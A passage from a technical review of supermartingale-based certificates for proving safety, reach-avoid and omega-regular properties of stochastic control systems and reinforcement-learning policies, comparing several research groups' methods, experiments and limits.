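Abate and colleagues illustrated it with a gambler who starts with $10, wins $1 with probability 0.51 and loses $1 with probability 0.49 in each round, and stops when the money runs out. The money eventually runs out with probability (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.67, so no certificate can prove that the gambler stops with probability 1.

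Now take the set of fortunes below $50. The gambler leaves this set, by reaching $50 before ruin, with probability

(1 − (49/51)¹⁰) / (1 − (49/51)⁵⁰) ≈ 0.38

Inside the set, the function 50 − x is never negative and falls by 0.02 per round on average until the gambler is ruined. With probability 1, the gambler therefore eventually either reaches $50 or is ruined. The probability of ruin is then at least 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Raising the limit to $100 increases this lower bound to 0.66, and raising it to $200 increases it to 0.6702. The true value is 0.6703.

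The April paper credits the rule that bounds the probability of leaving the set to the control theorist Harold Kushner, who published it in 1965. This is fair, because the rule uses a nonnegative function that must not rise on average, whereas the 2016 paper used repulsing supermartingales, which start out negative and must fall. Abate and colleagues credit Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić for stochastic invariants only under related work, although they took the termination rule in the gambler example from a 2022 paper that Chatterjee and Žikelić wrote with two others. Henzinger and colleagues credit the 2016 paper for stochastic invariants and build directly on its repulsing supermartingales.

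### How the two certificates differ

The choice of safety function affects what each method can prove easily. Suppose that Henzinger and colleagues' repulsing supermartingale starts at or below a negative number η and falls by at least ε per step on average. If its change in a single step always lies within an interval of length M, the system stays in the safe set with probability at least

1 − exp(8ηε/M²)

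In their main example, a position x starts between 2 and 3 and changes at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1. If x passes 100, it stops changing. The requirement is that x be at or below zero infinitely often. They used the function −9 + (5/16)x, which starts below −8, falls by 5/32 on average and satisfies the interval condition with M = 1. The bound is therefore 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.99995.

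A linear function is enough here because the walk drifts away from danger. But the gambler's fortune drifts towards the $50 limit, so a linear function that is larger at $50 than at $10 would rise on average. A nonnegative function of the kind in the April paper can handle this, but it needs a more complicated formula because it has to follow the true probability closely to give a good bound.

Henzinger and colleagues also used a different automaton, which has a single set of states to visit infinitely often but sometimes has to guess. For example, to recognise that a vehicle eventually stays in its lane for ever, it must guess when the vehicle has entered the lane for good. The safety function in their certificate and the function for repeated visits must therefore rely on the same guess.

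The largest difference is in completeness, meaning whether a certificate exists whenever the property holds. Abate and colleagues proved that a suitable set of states exists for any property that does not depend on a finite opening part of the run, which includes every Streett condition. Their proof uses the chance, recalculated at each new state, that the run will have the property. With probability 1, this chance tends to 1 on runs that have the property and to 0 on the others. Runs that stay in the set of states where the chance is above a small threshold therefore have the property with probability 1. Lowering the threshold brings the bound as close to the true probability as desired, and for systems with finitely many states the bound can be exact. The theorem does not guarantee that the functions for the probability-1 part exist. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledged that both parts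 of their certificate are incomplete.

Both sets of experiments are small, and they share no benchmark. Abate and colleagues used a solver to search for the gambler's certificate. Their lower bound rose from 0.380 with polynomials of degree 2 to 0.621 with degree 5, while the time rose from 9 to 88 seconds. Their upper bound was 0.671, so the lower bound could improve by at most 0.05. For two more complicated properties, their upper and lower bounds agreed to three decimal places. Henzinger and colleagues tried six verification tasks and five control tasks on variants of the one-dimensional walk, and proved a probability of 0.9999 in all eleven, each in under three minutes.

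Both groups wrote their functions and controllers as formulas, mostly polynomials, with unknown coefficients rather than as neural networks, and used SMT solvers to find the coefficients. Henzinger and colleagues reported that even the best solvers struggled, and suggested learning as a possible remedy. The 2023 survey had conjectured that the learner-verifier loop would work for certificates of more complicated properties, but neither paper tested this.

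### Complete certificates and a common framework

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) went further on completeness in May. They gave an example of a true result that no earlier omega-regular certificate built from ordinary numerical functions can prove, including both certificates from 2025. In the example, a casino lends without limit. A gambler starts with $1 and plays with a fair coin, but while in debt wins with a probability slightly below one half, say 45%. A solvent gambler eventually falls into debt with probability 1, and each time has at least an 18% chance of never getting out, so the gambler ends up in debt forever with probability 1. The earlier certificates cannot prove this because the expected time until a solvent gambler falls into debt is infinite, as with the fair random walk that has no ranking supermartingale.

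They solve this by adding "absorbing regions", from which the probability of ever returning to A is below some fixed number less than 1. In the casino example, A is solvency and the region is debt. A run that keeps visiting such a region will, with probability 1, visit A only finitely often. It is then enough to prove that the run always reaches B or an absorbing region, or leaves the safe set. This is a termination problem, for which complete rules already existed.

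Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues proved that suitable regions exist for every system of this type, including those with continuous states. But the termination rules they used are complete only when the states can be listed one by one, as in a program with integer variables. For such systems, a certificate exists whenever an omega-regular property holds with probability 1. If the probability is lower, a certificate exists for any bound below it. It is not yet known whether completeness extends to systems with continuous states, which include all the ISTA team's control tasks, or how to find these certificates automatically.

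Abate's *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (December 2025) had already arranged the known rules by the type of property they prove. Its reach-avoid rule is a theorem that combines the convergence of supermartingales with a bound on their maximum, as the RASM proof does. It comes after the rules for termination, repeated visits and safety, and before the omega-regular rules, for which Abate mainly cites the Oxford group's own papers. Abate treats the loop of training and checking as a general method for all these rules, but describes checking with SMT solvers, without the grids and Lipschitz constants of the ISTA verifier.

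## Use in safe reinforcement learning, 2023 to 2026

### Constraints, shields and proofs

The ISTA team designed its certificates for policies trained by reinforcement learning, but researchers in that field already had other approaches to safety. The most common is constrained training. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for a crash, alongside the reward, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a limit.

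An expected cost is usually an average over starting positions as well as random outcomes. If a policy always crashes from one of ten equally likely starting positions and never from the other nine, its expected cost is 0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0.1. No reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) with p = 0.9 exists for this policy, because the bound must hold from every state in the initial set. Constrained training also only tries to meet the limit, without proving that the finished policy does.

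In shielding, a monitor watches the running system and hands control to a backup policy when there are signs that an unsafe state is close. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) gave the need for a safe backup as a basic difference from their own approach in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*. A shield needs a model of the environment to provide guarantees, as Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) noted in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, and certificates share this drawback.

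Žikelić made the case for certificates in a December 2025 talk, *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*. His slides describe constrained training, which maximises reward under safety constraints, and newer versions that limit the worst outcomes instead of the average. His objection to all of them is "No guarantees on safety constraint satisfaction". He then listed five requirements: full automation, general continuous systems, hard formal guarantees, long or infinite time horizons, and allowance for randomness in the environment. The closing slide gives the aim as safe autonomy, "towards guaranteed safe AI", meaning AI whose safety rests on proofs rather than tests. The slides don't explain how to get from small control tasks to AI in general, and they list scalability as work in progress.

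The five requirements do not include high reward or working without a model, and other methods are strongest on these two points. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the example of a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting workers and should use as little battery power as possible. An RASM can prove that the vehicle is likely to arrive safely, but it does not account for battery use.

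Their algorithm learns by trial and error, without equations for the system. It estimates a function that, if computed exactly, gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely. The bound can be very loose because the function discounts the future, as is usual in reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always reaches the target safely after 100 steps gets a bound of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average discount on successful runs, but acknowledge that the result is no longer a certified bound.

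In return, they could train policies for a simulated one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah", both with random noise on their actions. The hopper reached the target in about 94% of runs and the cheetah in about 80%. These success rates are measured, not proven, but the systems are much more complicated than the two-variable tasks in the original RASM paper. The hopper also shows why a designer may not want the highest possible probability of reaching the target. When they raised the algorithm's probability setting to 0.8 or more, the cost rose sharply while the success rate hardly improved. At a setting of zero, the hopper kept its cost low by barely moving.

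### Splitting a long task

A single RASM is hard to find when a task has many stages. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) split such tasks into parts. Abhinav Verma of Pennsylvania State University joined the original four for this paper, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

The user describes the task in SpectRL, an existing language for instructions such as "reach A, then B" or "reach A or B", which can also specify places to avoid. An existing procedure turns the description into a graph without cycles. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is a reach-avoid subtask from one region to another.

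The algorithm goes through the nodes in order, starting with the initial region, which has probability 1. For each edge, it trains a policy and an RASM with the 2022 method, and uses binary search to find the highest probability it can prove. It multiplies this by the probability proved for the edge's starting node. If several edges lead to the same node, it keeps the highest result. It ignores edges from any node whose probability is below the one required for the whole task, since further multiplication cannot raise it.

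Multiplying the guaranteed probabilities is valid because each certificate covers every state in its starting region. The second guarantee therefore applies wherever in the intermediate region the first policy leaves the system. A guarantee that held only on average over starting states would not be enough, because the first policy might tend to arrive at the worst ones.

Žikelić and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid of rooms, in which an agent has to get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. Random noise disturbs every step. The 2022 method, applied to the whole task at once as a baseline, found no certificate. A policy trained on the whole task with ordinary reinforcement learning occasionally hit a wall.

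The compositional method certified nine of the subtasks, with probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%, given up to four hours for each. The best complete route has three subtasks, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which give a guarantee of 33.0% for the whole task. The simplest route, through the bottom right room, could not be completed because a subtask on it failed verification. A person splitting the task by hand might well have chosen that route.

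A guarantee of 33% is too low for a real vehicle, though the true probability may be much higher, since the runs that the team plotted all stayed clear of the walls. Because the subtasks' guarantees are multiplied together, long chains get weak guarantees. Ten subtasks certified at 90% each give only 35% for the whole. Splitting a task further can also lower the guarantee. For one stretch across two rooms, the single certificate gave 57.7%, while the two shorter subtasks together give 75.1% × 71.4%, or about 53.6%.

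The team therefore also looked for more probability in each certificate. Let λ be the level that an RASM must reach at the unsafe states, so that the original bound is 1 − 1/λ. If V falls on average to at most γ times its present value at each step, for some γ below 1, and the system needs at least N steps to reach danger, the bound improves to

1 − γᴺ/λ

They showed that every RASM has such a γ. To find N, they divided λ − 1, the rise in V needed to reach an unsafe state, by the largest rise possible in one step. In their example, V has Lipschitz constant 5, the system moves at most 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99. For λ = 10, N is 18 and the bound rises from 90% to about 91.7%.

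They also reported a rise from 99% to about 99.9% for λ = 100, but this cannot happen in the nine rooms with the same constants. The block is 3 units wide and 3 long, so no two points are more than 6 apart in the distance they use (horizontal plus vertical). A function with Lipschitz constant 5 can therefore rise by at most 30, short of the 99 required. A steeper function could reach that level, but it would make N smaller. The theorem is correct, but its benefit is limited by how many steps away the danger is.

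### When the model is missing or wrong

All these proofs depend on a model of the system. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger adapted the method to systems that the designer can run but whose equations are unknown. They replaced the verifier with a monitor that records the states where something goes wrong during runs. The learner then retrains the policy and certificate on those states.

They worked with deterministic systems and used barrier functions, an older kind of safety certificate, rather than supermartingales. A barrier function is nonnegative at the initial states and negative at the unsafe ones, and a condition on its rate of change prevents it from falling below zero. The monitor flags collisions and any observed state where the barrier function violates one of its conditions, so it often warns of a collision before it happens. A second version estimates how much time remains before a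 violation.

Yu and colleagues tested their monitor mainly on a simulated delivery drone with eight state variables, flying among 1,024 other drones. The policy and the barrier function came from an existing method. They compared their monitor with a simple one that records only collisions. The table gives averages over 50 further runs.

| Version | Violations found for retraining | Time outside unsafe states | Time the rate condition held |
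|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Repair from collisions only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| Repair from collisions and certificate violations | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |

The certificate monitor cut the time in unsafe states from about 6% to 0.9%, using fewer examples than the simple monitor. The certificate is useful as a source of training data, but it no longer proves that the final policy is safe. After the repair, its rate condition still failed more than 9% of the time, and even a perfect score on 50 runs would leave other states unchecked. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that a repaired policy could be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. They recommended starting with a policy that is already safe at least 90% of the time.

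A different problem arises when the proof is valid but the real system differs from the model. In a random system, one bad step doesn't show this, because the certificate only has to decrease on average. The monitor that Giacobbe and colleagues proposed gathers evidence over many steps by placing imaginary bets. According to the model, their robot should slip backwards a quarter of the time. The monitor starts with $1 and bets on slips at fair odds. If it always stakes an eighth of its money, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 if the model is right. If the robot really slips half the time, the money typically grows by about 10% per step and passes $20 after about 32 steps. If the model is right, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the robot runs, so an alarm set at $20 is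 unlikely to go off falsely.

The actual monitor varies its stakes according to past observations. On three control systems with altered dynamics, the version that gave most weight to observations from nearby states raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, against 29.7% for the version that weighted all observations equally. On 16 neural controllers and certificates from the logarithmic RASM work, the figures were 43.1% and 10.7%. When the team weakened one controller by 20%, every version of the monitor caught the fault in every run, but at 5% every version missed it in more than half of the runs, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a certificate still holds.

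If the designer knows only the range of a parameter, such as a failure rate, a single certificate can sometimes cover the whole range. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) did this by treating the unknown parameters as part of the state. They used solvers, not learning, to search for polynomial certificates, and tested the method only on variants of a one-dimensional random walk.

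### Value functions as certificates

Abate, Contro and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning could produce the certificate itself. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives the expected total discounted reward from each state under a policy.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the target, and stays there once it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value in the target is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent is certain to arrive in n steps, the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. Subtracting the value from 10 gives 0 in the target, 1 at one step away, 1.9 at two steps and 2.71 at three. This difference is never negative and falls at every step until the agent arrives, so it looks like a ranking supermartingale.

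A ranking supermartingale needs a fixed minimum decrease, but this function decreases by less than 0.006 on the first step from 50 steps away, and by even less from further away. The theorem therefore assumes a single limit on the expected time to reach the target from any relevant starting state.

Abate and colleagues proved this for general omega-regular properties, using the Oxford group's certificate for pairs of sets A and B, where a run must visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. They proposed two reward designs. The first gives a reward in B and in any state from which the run will never visit A or B again. Finding those states is usually unrealistic, but the problem does not arise if the task is only to visit B infinitely often. The second design gives a reward in B and a penalty in the rest of A, and discounts only at states in A or B. It requires a bound on the expected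 number of visits to A before the run reaches B, and a reward large enough compared with the penalty.

Both theorems also assume that the policy satisfies the property with probability 1, and that someone can supply a set of states that contains the starting states and that the system never leaves. These assumptions guarantee that the exact value function will pass the certificate check. But any function that passes the check gives a valid proof, however it was found. Reinforcement learning could therefore replace the learner in the learner-verifier loop, but a verifier would still have to check the result.

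Abate and colleagues ran their experiments without reinforcement learning, in a maze on a 20-by-20 grid where a move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time and sideways otherwise. For each of eight properties, they chose one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not, and calculated the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. Both reward designs gave valid certificates for the eight good policies and failed for the others, including one that succeeds 83% of the time. PRISM, an established model checker, confirmed the probabilities.

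This supports the theory, but the practical difficulty is that a neural network trained on samples has approximation errors, and an error of 0.01 could hide the fall of 0.006 in the example above. Abate and colleagues left neural value functions and continuous states to future work.

### Citations and actual use

The team's own compositional paper is the clearest use of both the RASM and its algorithm in reinforcement learning, applying the 2022 method to every subtask. The monitoring and parametric papers also apply to RASMs, but Žikelić co-wrote both, and Henzinger co-wrote the monitoring paper. Among outside groups, Badings and colleagues have done the most with the method, extending the algorithm and testing their version against the older one. They check and retrain neural policies, but their contribution is to verification, and they propose no new way to maximise reward.

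None of the outside reinforcement learning papers discussed here tests its method against RASM. Pan and colleagues cite the 2022 paper twice, once for the assumption that the system never leaves its state space and once as an example of searching for a function that bounds the reach-avoid probability. They compare their algorithm with five others, all from reinforcement learning. A direct comparison with RASM would be awkward because the RASM verifier needs equations that their algorithm does not need, and their algorithm produces no proof. The citations are not entirely independent, since Bai Xue, their corresponding author, had worked with Žikelić and others on a 2025 comparison of reach-avoid methods.

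The value-function paper likewise cites the reach-avoid and compositional papers as related work, but its theorems build on the Oxford group's certificates. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (October 2026) cites both the ISTA team's 2023 survey and the value-function paper. It mentions reach-avoid tasks, the problem for which the team designed the RASM, only as a possible extension.

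None of these papers reports a test on a physical machine. The drone, the hopper and the agent in the nine rooms were simulated, and the value-function results came from exact calculation on a grid.
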